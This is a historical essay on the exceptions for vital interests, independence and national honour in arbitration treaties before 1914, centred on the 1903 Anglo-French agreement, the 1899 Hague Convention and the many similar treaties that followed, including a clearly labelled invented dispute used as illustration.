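# Exceptions for vital interests, independence and national honour in arbitration treaties before 1914

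## Arbitration between states around 1900 and the first exceptions for honour and vital interests

In the years before the First World War, governments in Europe and the Americas signed many treaties promising to arbitrate their future legal disputes. In arbitration, the states in a dispute choose judges and accept their decision, the award, as binding. Few governments would promise this without limit. Many of the treaties excepted any dispute that touched a state's vital interests, independence or honour, and each state generally decided for itself whether a dispute did so. Lawyers and diplomats therefore argued about what, if anything, such a treaty obliged a government to do. Both the exceptions and this difficulty existed before the Anglo-French agreement of October 1903, which made the exceptions standard.

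### How states set up an arbitration

Unlike the other peaceful methods of the period, arbitration ends in a binding decision. Under the convention that 26 states negotiated at The Hague in 1899, a mediator can only advise, and a commission of inquiry only reports on facts, leaving governments free to decide what to do with the report. Article 18 commits states that agree to arbitrate to "submit loyally to the Award" (English text in Centre for International Law, *1899 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, 2019).

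Darby was secretary of the Peace Society, which campaigned for arbitration, and had collected several centuries of schemes and treaties. His *International Arbitration. International Tribunals* (1904) describes how two governments submit a dispute to arbitration. They first agree formally to refer it to an independent tribunal and to abide by the award. The arbitrators they choose must then accept the task. The governments put the reference in writing in a special agreement, which diplomats called by the French word *compromis*. It states the question, summarises the points of fact or law in dispute, limits the tribunal's powers and sometimes lays down the procedure.

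A convention of January 1880 between the United States and France, which Darby reprints, had most of these parts. Citizens of each country were claiming against the other's government for wartime damage. The American claims concerned French acts during the war in Mexico, the war with Germany of 1870–71 and the Paris Commune; the French claims concerned American acts between April 1861 and August 1866, during the Civil War and its aftermath. The two governments sent the claims to three commissioners, one named by the American president, one by the French government and one by the Emperor of Brazil, and any two could make an award. They also barred the commissioners from hearing any claim based on the emancipation or loss of slaves. Both sides knew what had happened in these wars and roughly which claims to expect, so they could specify exactly what to exclude.

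The wording of the question could also determine how the arbitrators decided it. Holls (1900), a member of the American delegation in 1899, compared two recent cases in *The Peace Conference at the Hague*. In the dispute over seal hunting in the Bering Sea, Britain and the United States put five precise questions to the arbitrators, including what exclusive rights Russia had exercised there before it ceded Alaska. In the dispute over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, the parties asked for a boundary line and allowed the arbitrators to weigh the equities of the case. Holls thought that the first tribunal had acted as a court, while the second seemed to have looked for a compromise between interests. A government that signed a special agreement therefore kept a good deal of control over what it risked.

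A government that signs a general arbitration treaty knows much less about what it is agreeing to arbitrate, since the treaty covers disputes that have not yet arisen. The Institute of International Law, a society of jurists, recognised both kinds of agreement in its model rules of 1875. States could agree to arbitrate an existing dispute, or could bind themselves in advance to arbitrate either all future disputes or a stated class of them. Writers of the time called this advance duty obligatory arbitration. A few such duties existed by 1899. Holls mentions one that the members of the International Postal Union had accepted for postal questions, and treaties between the Netherlands and Portugal (1894) and between Italy and Argentina (1898).

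Even without an exception for honour or vital interests, a state could avoid arbitration it had promised. Under the Institute's rules, if the treaty named no arbitrators, each side chose one and those two chose a third. If one side refused to help form the tribunal, the agreement to arbitrate lapsed. Many treaties also left the parties to negotiate a special agreement once a dispute arose. Wilson (1929), in *Reservation Clauses in Agreements for Obligatory Arbitration*, pointed out that such a treaty may look obligatory but be voluntary in reality, because a government can decline to conclude the special agreement.

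### What the 1899 Hague Convention created and what it left voluntary

Tsar Nicholas II of Russia proposed the first Hague peace conference in August 1898, mainly in the hope of limiting armaments. According to Hershey's *Convention for the Peaceful Adjustment of International Differences* (1908), the delegates soon found that aim impracticable and worked mostly on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Their convention was dated 29 July 1899 and entered into force on 4 September 1900, according to the University of Minnesota's *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*.

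The convention's main creation was the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Each signatory could name up to four people of recognised competence in international law for six-year terms, and a bureau at The Hague kept the list of names and the archives. Two governments with a dispute could pick their arbitrators from the list. If they could not agree on a tribunal, each named two arbitrators and the four chose an umpire. Hershey called the institution "a panel or list of judges rather than a court". The convention spared governments the long search for judges and rules, but one government could not bring another before the court without the other's consent. Article 31, printed in the official French in the UK Treaty Series' *International Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* (1901), required states that resorted to arbitration to sign a special agreement fixing the subject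 of the dispute and the extent of the arbitrators' powers.

Article 16 comes closest to a general commitment, but its signatories do not promise to use arbitration. They only recognise it as the most effective and equitable way to settle legal questions that diplomacy has failed to settle, especially questions about the meaning or application of treaties. Hull explains in *The Two Hague Conferences* that all but one delegation accepted the article without difficulty because each state would keep the right to decide whether a given case was a legal one. Romania alone entered a reservation, so that nobody could read the article as a promise to arbitrate.

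Under Article 19 the signatories reserve the right to conclude new treaties that extend obligatory arbitration to any cases they think suitable, a right sovereign states already had. During debate on a neighbouring article, about the kinds of dispute an arbitration treaty may cover, Baron de Bildt of Sweden and Norway asked why the conference should "inscribe a law which all the world has already". Three other delegates answered that doing so would give the conference's approval to existing treaties and encourage governments to make more. The same defence applies to Article 19, which imposes no duty of its own.

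The phrase that later treaties adopted does appear in the convention, but in the part on commissions of inquiry. Article 9 recommends such commissions for disputes of fact "involving neither honour nor vital interests". The signatories included this restriction even though the inquiries were optional and their findings were not binding. Two of the signatories ignored it five years later. In October 1904 the Russian Baltic fleet attacked British fishing boats at the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, and public anger in England threatened to lead to war. Both governments nevertheless proposed an inquiry, although, as Hershey observes, a question of honour seemed to be at stake. The restriction therefore mattered only when a government wanted a reason to refuse an inquiry.

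### The Pan-American plan of 1890

States had excluded matters from arbitration long before this. Wilson cites the Swiss, who in 1355 submitted their quarrel with the Duke of Austria over Zug and Glarus to the Emperor Charles IV on condition that his award not affect the liberties of those places or their alliances with other cantons. That condition, too, protected specific interests in an existing dispute, whereas the plan that American governments drew up in Washington in 1890 had to cover future disputes that nobody could yet foresee.

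James G. Blaine, the American secretary of state, had brought the republics together for the First International Conference of American States. Arnoldson's *Pax mundi* (1892) prints the articles they agreed on. Article I adopts arbitration as a principle of American international law. Article II makes it obligatory in disputes about diplomatic and consular privileges, boundaries, territories, indemnities, navigation rights and treaties. Article III extends the duty to all other disputes, whatever their origin, except those described in Article IV. These are questions which, "in the judgment of any one of the nations involved in the controversy", could endanger that nation's independence. Arbitration is then optional for the nation that makes this judgment but remains "obligatory upon the adversary power".

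The drafters therefore explicitly let the state that wished to be excused judge whether the exception applied, and they gave nobody the task of checking its claim. But they limited the exception in two ways. It freed only the state that invoked it, so if that state chose to arbitrate after all, its opponent had to do so too. And Article IV qualifies only "the preceding article", which is Article III. Read literally, the exception does not cover the subjects listed in Article II, even disputes over territory, the kind most likely to threaten a state's existence. American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation* overlooks this difference when it summarises the text as an agreement to arbitrate everything except questions of independence.

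Blaine told the closing session that the delegates had produced a "new Magna Charta" that abolished war between the American republics. No government ratified the treaty, and the exception was never applied to a dispute.

### The Russian draft of 1899

At The Hague the Russian delegation tried a different method, explaining in a note to the conference why governments could accept voluntary arbitration for any dispute but obligatory arbitration only for some. In voluntary arbitration, both sides consent after the dispute has arisen and they have examined it. Obligatory arbitration does not require that later consent, and the Russians believed that no government would agree in advance to arbitrate every case that might affect its honour or its superior interests.

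Their second reason was that a tribunal could only apply a treaty as law, which would not satisfy a government that wanted to be rid of it. The great political treaties of Europe, in their view, recorded a passing balance between national forces, and disputes over such treaties were usually about whether to change or scrap them. This is a better argument than the appeal to honour, because it separates disputes by what a judge can do with them rather than by how strongly a government feels.

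The draft had three working rules, as Hull sets them out. The states would agree to arbitrate disputes of certain listed classes, so far as these touched neither their vital interests nor their national honour. Each state would remain sole judge of whether a case should go to arbitration, except for the cases on the list. The list itself followed, and it had two parts:

- claims for money damages that a state or its citizens had suffered through the illegal or negligent acts of another state or its citizens;
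- disputes over the interpretation or application of treaties on such matters as posts, telegraphs and railways, submarine cables, collisions at sea, international rivers and canals between oceans, copyright and patents, money, weights and measures, public health, animal disease and the vine pest phylloxera, inheritance, extradition, and boundaries where the question was purely technical.

How far this would have bound states depends on whether the exception applied to the listed cases. In Hull's account, it applied only to the general rule, and a state could not decide for itself whether to arbitrate a dispute on the list. That could have created a firm but narrow obligation. But Holls quotes the article containing the list, which imposes the duty only so far as the cases "do not affect vital interests or the national honor" of the parties. If that wording governed, the exception covered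 the listed cases too, and the draft named nobody to decide whether a government had invoked it rightly. Holls's version deserves more weight because he quotes the article, while Hull only describes it.

The Russians thought the list safe because its subjects were minor. They conceded that such questions very rarely caused wars, but argued that frequent small disputes soured relations until some chance incident could set off a large one. A routine way to settle small disputes would keep them from making serious cases harder to resolve. They added that this would work only if the conference defined precisely where the duty applied. For that they relied on the list of subjects, and they left the words "vital interests" and "national honour" unchanged.

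In committee, the delegates soon disagreed about which subjects were minor. Tobias Asser of the Netherlands proposed adding treaties on the care of the sick and wounded in war. Philipp Zorn of Germany replied that this would expose military operations to arbitration, and the committee rejected the idea. Holls, for the United States, then moved to strike two subjects from the list: the navigation of international rivers and interoceanic canals, and monetary treaties. He maintained that no American government could let a court made up mostly of Europeans rule on the St Lawrence, the Rio Grande or a future canal across Central America, which Americans had come to regard as part of their own coastline. As for monetary treaties, a major American party held that fixing the monetary standard was an act of sovereignty, and would take offence at seeing money classed with weights and measures. Holls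 feared that the treaty would become a partisan issue and fail in the Senate.

The committee gave way on both points. The Russians had listed canals as a technical matter, but for Washington they were close to a vital interest. The American delegation wanted the subjects removed even though the draft already excepted vital interests, perhaps because it doubted that the phrase would protect the canal, or that the Senate would believe it did.

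The committee approved the rest of the list on first reading, pending instructions from the governments. When it returned to the text on 4 July, Zorn moved to delete the whole article. Germany's stated reason was that states had too little experience of arbitration to bind themselves to it, and that a premature duty might cause discord. Zorn added that his government had already conceded much by accepting the Permanent Court. Fyodor Martens of Russia offered to drop the words "obligatory arbitration" and to replace the list with four classes of case taken from Germany's own treaties. Zorn refused this too, but he accepted that states might one day agree on a common list after trying out arbitration separately.

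One refusal was enough to block the article because the committee had so far worked by unanimity. Hull reports that some members wanted to send it forward on a majority vote, but the British, American, Italian and Austrian representatives would not abandon the rule. The committee dropped the Russians' first three articles and merged the remaining two into what became Article 19. A cable of the same day in the Auckland Star's *The Peace Conference* reported that arbitration was to be optional except under special conventions.

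Holls adds that Germany had agreed to the Permanent Court on the understanding that all compulsory provisions would be dropped. He had taken part in the talks in Berlin and did not regret the concession. He wrote that the duty to arbitrate was "of no importance whatever" compared with a court that all the great powers supported, especially with the phrase about vital interests and national honour attached. He was defending a deal he had helped to make, but he had also worked through the draft line by line, and he judged that the exception left little worth fighting for.

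No delegation at The Hague had proposed obligatory arbitration of every dispute, so any general treaty would have to exclude some disputes. Governments named the exceptions but did not define them. Wilson notes that members of the Institute of International Law tried to define national honour and vital interests in 1904, and found "independence" ambiguous as well. The Belgian jurist Édouard Descamps suggested replacing "national honour" and "vital interests" with "inalienable rights", but states would still have had to agree on which rights were inalienable. By then Britain and France had already signed a treaty that excepted vital interests, independence and honour without defining any of them.

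## The Anglo-French agreement of 1903

Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, and Paul Cambon, the French ambassador, signed the agreement in London on 14 October 1903. It has a preamble and three short articles. Under the agreement, a government that wanted to take a dispute to The Hague had to meet five conditions. The other government could object on any of the five, and nobody could overrule its objection.

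### Why the two governments wanted it

In 1898 Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. By 1903 relations were much better. Britain was no longer fighting the Boer War, which had turned much French opinion against it, and King Edward VII paid a friendly visit to Paris that spring.

Thomas Barclay, a British lawyer in Paris, had been pressing for a treaty. *The Times* had sent him there in 1876, and he stayed for more than thirty years, according to a notice of his memoirs in The Spectator (1914). *Is Working for Arbitration*, an American newspaper item in Utah Digital Newspapers, credits him with first raising the idea and says he had been president of the British Chamber of Commerce in Paris for two years. The item may overstate his role, since he was then in the United States campaigning for a similar treaty between that country and Britain. In the French parliament,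 Paul d'Estournelles de Constant, a delegate at The Hague in 1899, led a group of members who favoured arbitration.

British and French chambers of commerce passed resolutions for a permanent treaty, and on 11 May 1903 an MP named Beckett asked the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, whether the government would consider one. According to Hansard (1903), Balfour replied that the government would be glad to do anything it could with France to further its general policy of arbitration. Beckett had asked for a treaty of "conciliation", but Balfour thought that the chambers had used a different term, a distinction that mattered because a conciliator's advice is not binding.

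British ministers had already considered which disputes they could safely arbitrate. In 1896 Lord Salisbury, then prime minister, discussed the problem in a letter written during negotiations for a general arbitration treaty with the United States (printed in Barclay, 1917, *New Methods of Adjusting International Disputes and the Future*). Salisbury saw no objection to arbitrating claims for damages that a state brings on behalf of its citizens. He worried about claims to territory or sovereign rights, because other nations would take sides. He expected each great power to reject so many possible arbitrators that one foreigner would decide the case, with no jury to find the facts and no court of appeal to correct errors of law.

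Salisbury tried to meet this fear by changing who the judges were. Under the treaty signed in January 1897, three British and three American judges would hear territorial claims and grave questions of national rights. If fewer than five of the six agreed, either government could reject the award by protesting within three months. The treaty failed in the American Senate, by Barclay's count four votes short of the required two-thirds. The agreement of 1903 dealt with the same fear more simply, by excluding the gravest disputes, which Salisbury's plan would at least have let judges hear.

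The press liked the agreement but noticed how little it covered. London newspapers welcomed "even the limited" treaty as a great step and Parisian ones applauded it as a first step, according to a telegram in the Gisborne Times' *England and France* (1903). The Spectator thought that the treaty covered more than first appeared, including half a dozen questions of rights in Newfoundland and West Africa. It reported that legal disputes "may be referred" to The Hague. The treaty's word is "shall", although "may" describes the agreement rather well.

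The Spectator also hinted that something far more important lay behind the agreement, but said that discussing it would be harmful. In April 1904 the two governments signed a wide colonial settlement, the start of the Entente Cordiale. Asked in June 1905 whether the settlement had resulted from the arbitration treaty, Balfour said that there was no connection between them (Hansard (1905)). Neither text depended on the other, but The Spectator's hint suggests that informed people saw the treaty as a friendly preliminary to something larger. The magazine had given the Newfoundland quarrel as an example of a dispute that arbitration could now resolve, but the two governments ended it in the 1904 settlement without going to The Hague.

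### The three articles

The official text, published in the Treaty Series as *Agreement between the United Kingdom and France* (1903), first notes that the 1899 Hague Convention left its signatories free to make further arbitration agreements. In Article I, the two countries agree to send disputes to the Permanent Court of Arbitration if diplomacy has failed to settle them and they are of a legal nature or concern the interpretation of treaties between the two countries. The article excludes disputes that affect the vital interests, independence or honour of the two states, or that concern the interests of third parties.

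Article II requires the governments to conclude a special agreement before taking each case to the court. It must define the matter in dispute, the arbitrators' powers, and the time limits for forming the tribunal and for each stage of the procedure. Article III limits the 1903 agreement to five years from signature. France ratified it on 29 January 1904 and Britain on 5 February, according to the UK Parliament's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and France*.

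Most of the 1903 agreement came from earlier texts. Its description of legal disputes resembles the one in Article 16 of the Hague Convention, and Barclay traces its exceptions to Article 10 of the Russian draft of 1899. The agreement drops the Russian draft's list of subjects, so it covers any legal dispute between the two countries, but it adds independence and the interests of third parties to the draft's exceptions.

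The English and French texts stand side by side, and no clause gives one of them priority. They differ in ways that could have mattered to a court:

| Point | English | French | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a dispute must not do to vital interests, independence or honour | "affect" them | "mettre en cause", to call them into question or put them at stake | The French exception is narrower, since a dispute can affect an interest without putting it at stake |
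| Whose outside interests count | "third Parties" | "tierces Puissances", third Powers | The English could cover a private company; the French covers only states |
| Which questions the preamble has in mind | those the parties "consider possible" to submit | those they "jugeront possible", will judge possible | Both point to the parties' own opinion, but about making agreements, not about a particular dispute |

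The exceptions are also oddly worded in both languages, protecting the interests and honour "of the two Contracting States". Taken literally, this excludes a dispute only if it touches both countries, so France could not refuse arbitration if only its own honour was at stake. Wilson instead reads the agreement as excluding anything that either party might regard as affecting its own interests or honour. His reading is more sensible, since a dispute vital to one country is often minor for the other.

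### An invented dispute

Suppose an old commercial treaty lets British ships use a French port in West Africa on the same terms as French ships. In 1906 the governor of the colony imposes a quarantine charge on ships arriving from neighbouring British ports, and in practice only British traders pay it. The British government wants the money back and proposes arbitration, but the French government wants to keep the charge.

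Britain argues that the dispute is about the meaning of a treaty. France replies that the treaty deals with trade, whereas quarantine is public health policy, so there is no legal question to decide. France's argument is weak, but no tribunal exists yet to rule on it.

The duty to arbitrate also applies only if diplomacy has failed. The agreement sets no time limit for negotiations, so France can offer more talks, request a report from the governor, and maintain that a settlement is still possible. If it does this until October 1908 and then declines to renew the agreement, the duty may expire before anyone has heard the case.

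If Britain insists that the talks are over, France can invoke the exceptions. It can call control of the harbour a vital interest because the French navy takes on coal there. Or, if the Paris newspapers have taken the British complaint as an accusation that a French governor invented an epidemic, the government can say that French honour is involved.

A German company runs the warehouses and keeps a share of the charge. France can point out that an award against France would cost the company money. That might be enough to exclude the dispute under the English text. Under the French text, Germany itself would need to have an interest, and France could suggest that it does.

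Even if France gives way on all of this, the governments still have to agree on what to ask the arbitrators. Britain wants them to decide whether the treaty forbids the charge and, if so, to order repayment. France wants them to decide only whether the governor had reason to fear disease. Each may honestly believe that its question is the real one. But the arbitrators have no case to hear until the governments sign a special agreement, and Article II contains no procedure for settling a disagreement over what it should ask.

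A year after signing the agreement, Britain and France took a dispute to arbitration under it. France had given some subjects of the Sultan of Muscat, in south-eastern Arabia, papers allowing their dhows (sailing vessels) to fly the French flag. Barclay reports that the ships' masters used their immunity from search to carry slaves, arms and ammunition. Britain and France had promised each other in 1862 to respect the Sultan's independence, and they now disagreed about how far the French papers could limit his authority over his subjects.

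Their special agreement of 13 October 1904, printed in the Treaty Series' *Agreements between the United Kingdom and France* (1905), submitted the question expressly under Article I of the 1903 agreement. Each government would name one arbitrator, and those two would choose an umpire, or the King of Italy would if they could not agree within a month. The governments allowed three months for the opening written cases, three more for the replies and one for final arguments. The tribunal then had to meet within a fortnight and normally decide within thirty days. The special agreement also needed ratification, which gave each government another chance to withdraw. The governments exchanged ratifications in January 1905, and in August the tribunal decided that the French flag did not exempt the dhows' owners and masters from the Sultan's jurisdiction.

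Legal writers had long wondered whether limited arbitration was worth having. In the 1880s James Lorimer, a professor at Edinburgh, asked whether the cases left to arbitrators were not just those that diplomats had always settled, perhaps more quietly. Barclay replied that diplomats would probably have settled such cases if they could have done so that easily. The Muscat dispute supports Barclay, because Britain and France had resolved much larger quarrels in April 1904 and still needed arbitrators for Muscat. But the dispute hardly endangered peace, since Balfour told the Commons while the case was pending that no outstanding question was likely to disturb relations with France.

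### Who decides whether an exception applies

Nothing in the agreement makes each government the sole judge of its own vital interests, independence or honour. By contrast, the Pan-American plan of 1890 explicitly left the question of independence to the judgment of the nation concerned, and Salisbury's first draft of 1896 excluded any difference that "in the judgment of either Power" materially affected its honour or the integrity of its territory. His negotiators later dropped that clause, but the British government had certainly seen such wording before 1903.

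A lawyer could therefore have argued from the omission that whether a dispute affects a country's vital interests is an objective question, and that a government that wrongly refuses to arbitrate breaks the treaty even if it acts in good faith. This argument fits the words of Article I at least as well as the usual reading does.

Nobody could enforce the 1903 agreement. The Permanent Court of Arbitration had no sitting judges who could hear a complaint that France or Britain had misused an exception. Article 48 of the 1899 Convention allowed a tribunal to rule on its own competence by interpreting the special agreement and other treaties, but under Article II of the 1903 agreement the two governments had to conclude a special agreement before they could go to a tribunal. A government that thought its honour was involved could refuse to sign.

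Barclay therefore thought it "obvious" that the treaty depended on the consent of both parties, and that either could set it aside by contending that a matter was vital or involved national honour. He and Wilson were describing how the agreement worked, and their description did not depend on a clause giving the parties this right, because the need for a special agreement had the same effect. A clause letting arbitrators review the exceptions would not by itself have removed this right, since a government could still have prevented the case from starting by rejecting every draft of the question.

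The Muscat case also shows that an exception kept a dispute from arbitrators only when one of the governments chose to raise it. The dispute was over the Sultan's authority over his own subjects, which plainly concerned the interests of a third party, and probably of a third Power, so Article I appeared to exclude it. Britain and France still sent it to The Hague under Article I, and the tribunal recited that article in its award without difficulty (Qatar Digital Library's *Muscat Arbitration*).

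This still left a small obligation. Wilson observes that if no foreigner may decide whether honour or vital interests are involved, a signatory's only duty is to consider the question in good faith. A French minister who privately thought the quarantine charge trivial but called it vital to avoid losing would break his country's promise, though Britain could not prove it before a tribunal.

The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, in an article reproduced by StudyLight, points out that even an award had no legal sanction and depended, like an ordinary treaty, on the good faith of the parties and the pressure of public opinion. But a government that ignores an award is defying a decision that everyone can read, whereas one that invokes its vital interests can claim to be keeping the treaty, which gives the public much less basis for objecting.

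Barclay saw some merit in the escape clause, because it might be better for a state to leave a treaty through the treaty's own provisions than to violate it. This argument is persuasive when a government faces a real emergency, but less so when it expects to lose an ordinary claim. The agreement offered no way to distinguish the two cases.

### What the three terms meant

The terms "vital interests", "independence" and "national honour" had no settled meanings. Members of the Institute of International Law failed to settle them in 1904, and other writers gave conflicting accounts. A government could therefore stretch the terms with less risk of embarrassment than if their meanings had been settled.

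Barclay identified vital interests by elimination, setting aside the cases that were certainly not vital and then those that an award of damages could settle. This left a state's territorial independence or integrity, its freedom to choose its own government, laws and institutions, its power to receive political refugees, and its right to allow free expression even about foreign affairs. *Recent Arbitration Treaties Concluded by the United States*, an American editorial of 1908, looked instead at the kind of question involved. It argued that the interests governments called vital were probably fundamentally political, and so unsuitable for judges even when they had a legal side. The two tests can give different answers for a boundary dispute, which may depend entirely on an old map and the wording of a treaty and yet decide who owns a province.

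"Independence" could mean, narrowly, a state's existence or, more widely, its freedom to run its own affairs. The 1908 editorial took the narrow sense, as did the American senator Elihu Root, whom Wilson quotes from a later Senate debate. Root did not see how a court could decide a question involving a nation's independence, because that would amount to "a right of capital punishment". In that sense, the exception would almost never apply between Britain and France. But it could apply constantly in the wide sense, since most treaties limit what a government may do at home. France could invoke it in the invented quarantine dispute, for example, by saying that foreigners were telling it how to run a port.

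Honour caused the most disagreement. The editorial called the expression "so indefinite as to be well-nigh meaningless" and argued that this was one reason to keep questions of honour from judges. But a government could also use so vague a word to keep any dispute from them. Root thought most questions supposed to involve honour could go to a court. James Bryce, the British jurist and politician, went further at a congress of jurists in 1904. In a passage Barclay quotes, he argued that questions of honour were often those most in need of arbitration, because a nation that has taken a public stand finds it hardest to back down on them. A third party's decision lets it give way without losing dignity.

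Bryce's argument is the strongest of these because it makes the usual reason for the exception a reason against it. Governments excluded questions of honour because, they said, nobody could expect them to submit such questions to strangers. If Bryce was right, these were the disputes in which a stranger's decision would help them most. Barclay agreed that the wrong cases came under the exception. He thought that unskilled diplomacy could turn any question into one of honour, often through an overheated argument about what had begun as a point of law.

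The editorial also pointed out to critics of the exceptions that two governments could still arbitrate an excluded matter by special agreement. Britain and the United States had done so in 1871 over the *Alabama*, a British-built warship that had destroyed American merchant ships during the Civil War. But they had done it without a general arbitration treaty, so this does not show that such a treaty helps with excluded disputes.

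In 1907 Barclay proposed to drop "vital interests" and "national honour" and to exclude disputes that affected a state's internal laws or institutions, its independence or its territorial integrity. The Interparliamentary Union, an association of members of parliaments, suggested dropping honour, keeping independence and vital interests, and adding the "sovereign authority" of each country. Neither version was clearly narrower than the wording it was meant to replace. Treaties about trade and taxation nearly always affect internal laws. In 1905 a Hague tribunal had decided whether Japan's treaties with Britain, France and Germany allowed it to charge a house tax on certain foreign leaseholders. Under Barclay's wording, Japan would have had a plausible reason not to arbitrate that dispute.

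The British and French governments did not change the text when they renewed the agreement. On 14 October 1908, the day it was due to expire, Cambon and Sir Edward Grey, by then foreign secretary, extended it for five years through the Treaty Series' *Exchange of Notes between the United Kingdom and France* (1908). On 14 October 1913, they extended it to October 1918 through the Treaty Series' *Exchange of Notes between the United Kingdom and France* (1913). Neither exchange defined the exceptions or named anyone to decide when they applied.

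## The treaties copied from it, 1904 to 1914

Other governments soon signed agreements like the Anglo-French one. France concluded a treaty with Italy on 25 December 1903, and Britain did so on 1 February 1904. By the middle of December 1904, Britain had signed six more general arbitration treaties and France five. One of Britain's partners was Germany, whose delegation had blocked obligatory arbitration at The Hague in 1899. The Anglo-German agreement of 12 July 1904 repeated the Anglo-French formula, including its exceptions, so Germany could accept it without changing its position on obligatory arbitration. In 1909 the two governments extended the agreement, first for one year and then until 12 July 1914.

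### How many treaties there were

In *Revised List of Arbitration Treaties* (1912), Denys Myers counted 163 treaties between pairs of states from 1899 to 1 July 1912, or 154 without the nine that newer treaties had superseded. He compiled the list for the World Peace Foundation, a Boston organisation that promoted arbitration. His enlarged list, *Arbitration engagements now existing in treaties, treaty provisions and national constitutions* (1915), goes back to 1828. It has only 38 treaties for 1851 to 1900, according to Hudson (1933), in *The Permanent Court of Arbitration*.

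Governments signed 49 of the treaties in 1904 and 1905, nine in the next two years, and 54 in 1908 and 1909. The United States or Brazil was a party to 44 of those 54, so most of these came from two foreign ministries that offered much the same terms to everyone. Brazil's government approved 23 of its treaties on 31 December 1910.

These totals depend on what Myers included. He counted only two-party treaties, which leaves out agreements among several states, such as the one that set up a Central American court in 1907. He made a separate category for commercial treaties that provide for arbitration only of disputes about their own terms, of which American states had made 141 since 1832. He did count treaties that governments had signed but not yet ratified, and he warned readers to be suspicious of any still incomplete after three years. He recorded exchanges of ratifications for only seven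 of Brazil's thirty treaties. He also listed seven treaties with the joint kingdom of Sweden and Norway as fourteen, because the two countries separated in 1905 and the treaties stayed in force for each.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration began publishing its own collection of arbitration treaties in 1911. Hudson counted 125 treaties concluded between 1899 and 1914 in that volume and its later series. Myers found more over a shorter period, probably because the court's collection contains only treaties that governments had sent to its bureau.

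At the second Hague conference in 1907, Léon Bourgeois of France gave a much lower figure of 33 obligatory arbitration treaties of all types since 1899. Myers lists 78 up to the opening of that conference. Several of these, including most of Portugal's, were still unratified in 1907, and Bourgeois may have left such treaties out. Joseph Choate, the chief American delegate, believed there were some thirty among European nations alone, "all substantially to the same purport" (*Obligatory Arbitration and the Hague Conferences*, 1908). If both estimates were right, almost none of Bourgeois's 33 treaties could have involved Latin American states, yet Spain had signed nine treaties with them in 1902.

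None of these counts gives the number of treaties that contained the three exceptions. Myers wrote only that the "average treaty" did, but his notes are enough to estimate a rough minimum. The 26 treaties that the United States signed in 1908 and 1909 had the same terms, and the 27 others that Brazil signed from 1909 to 1911 were similar in scope, which makes 53. If Choate was right that the European treaties were nearly all alike, the ones Britain and France signed between 1903 and 1906 bring the total to about seventy, nearly half the list. Myers put all thirty of Brazil's treaties in the restricted class. He must have been wrong about at least one, because he also wrote that Argentina's treaties of 1899 to 1905 excepted only constitutional provisions, and the 1905 treaty was with Brazil.

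The treaties were unevenly spread. Myers counted 49 sovereign states, which could have formed 1,176 pairs, so about one pair in eight had a treaty. He did not think the missing treaties mattered much, because most states had too little contact to quarrel seriously. But Germany had only two treaties, with Britain and Venezuela, and none with France, Russia or Austria-Hungary. Brazil and China, by contrast, had a treaty with each other that excepted disputes over honour and independence. Myers observed that neighbours and rivals were naturally careful about promising to arbitrate, and that the smaller, less military states had usually led the way. The number of treaties is therefore a poor measure of how far governments had committed themselves to arbitrating the quarrels most likely to cause a war.

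### How the wording varied

In *Restrictive Clauses In International Arbitration Treaties*, the German jurist Hans Wehberg (1913) sorted the treaties by their exceptions, quoting a clause from the Permanent Court's collection to illustrate each type. His examples run roughly from the widest duty to arbitrate to the narrowest, beginning with the treaty between Denmark and Italy, which covered every dispute. The others appear below, together with the Anglo-German agreement and one of Brazil's treaties, which belong with the Anglo-American text.

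| Treaty | Disputes covered | Disputes excepted |
|---|---|---|
| Spain–Uruguay, 1902 | All | Those affecting "the fundamental precepts of the Constitution" of either country |
| Denmark–Spain, 1905 | All | Those concerning vital interests or independence |
| Belgium–Denmark, 1905 | Listed classes, including the interpretation of most treaties between the two | Those concerning vital interests or independence |
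| Britain–Germany, 1904; Britain–United States, 1908 | Legal disputes and the interpretation of treaties | Those affecting vital interests, independence or honour, or concerning third parties |
| Brazil–China, 1909 | The same | The same |
| Greece–Spain, 1909 | Listed classes, including the interpretation of most treaties between the two | Those concerning honour, vital interests, independence or sovereignty |

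If a crowd tore down the flag of a foreign consulate and the consul's government demanded a public apology, whether the two governments had to arbitrate would depend on their treaty. Spain and Uruguay would have to, since an apology would hardly affect either country's constitution. Denmark and Spain would have to unless one of them claimed that the apology affected its vital interests or independence. Belgium and Denmark would have to only if the dispute fell within a category listed in their treaty, perhaps because it involved a consular convention. Britain or Germany could refuse by claiming that its honour was involved. Greece or Spain could do the same under their treaty, and could also claim that policing its own streets was a matter of sovereignty.

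"Sovereignty" is the broadest of these exceptions, since it plainly covers what "independence" covered only in its wide sense. Disputes over a customs duty, a port charge or the arrest of a sailor could all be said to concern sovereignty. The Greek and Spanish governments had also shortened their list of subjects for arbitration. They agreed to arbitrate disputes over their treaties with each other, but not over treaties that other powers had joined. This excluded the postal, telegraph and similar conventions, which Russia had thought safe enough for obligatory arbitration in 1899.

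Leaving out honour probably made less difference than it seems. A determined government could argue that its reputation was a vital interest, and nobody had defined vital interests closely enough to prove it wrong. But it would have had to argue in public that an insult such as a torn flag affected its vital interests. The Danish–Spanish treaty was also much wider than the Anglo-French agreement because it covered political disputes as well as legal ones.

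No single ranking of these treaties can be exact, because they differ in the subjects they cover as well as in their exceptions. The treaty between Belgium and Denmark has fewer exceptions than the Anglo-American one but covers only listed subjects. A legal claim outside that list would come under the Anglo-American treaty but not the Belgian–Danish one.

Brazil's treaties changed the choice of arbitrators more than the range of disputes they could hear. Under the treaty with China, either party could have the case sent to a head of state, a friendly government or arbitrators from outside the Permanent Court's list. This might reassure a government that disliked the names on the list, but it also gave the parties more to agree on before a case could begin. Wilson adds that Brazil's treaties with European states gave neither side a way to bring a case on its own. Other governments used their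 own wording. In a commercial treaty of 1908, Mexico and Honduras refused to arbitrate any question that might involve an offence against their "national integrity or dignity".

A government's choice of exceptions seems to have had little to do with any settled view of its own honour. On 15 September 1905 Denmark signed a treaty with France that Myers describes as identical to the Anglo-French agreement. Its treaty with Spain, signed on 1 December, did not except honour, and its treaty with Italy, signed on 14 December, excepted nothing. Spain later excepted honour in its treaties with the United States in 1908 and Greece in 1909. The simplest explanation is that the more cautious partner usually set the terms. Denmark was ready to arbitrate everything with Italy, so it presumably accepted the exception with France to get a treaty, rather than because it thought arbitration with France threatened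 its honour.

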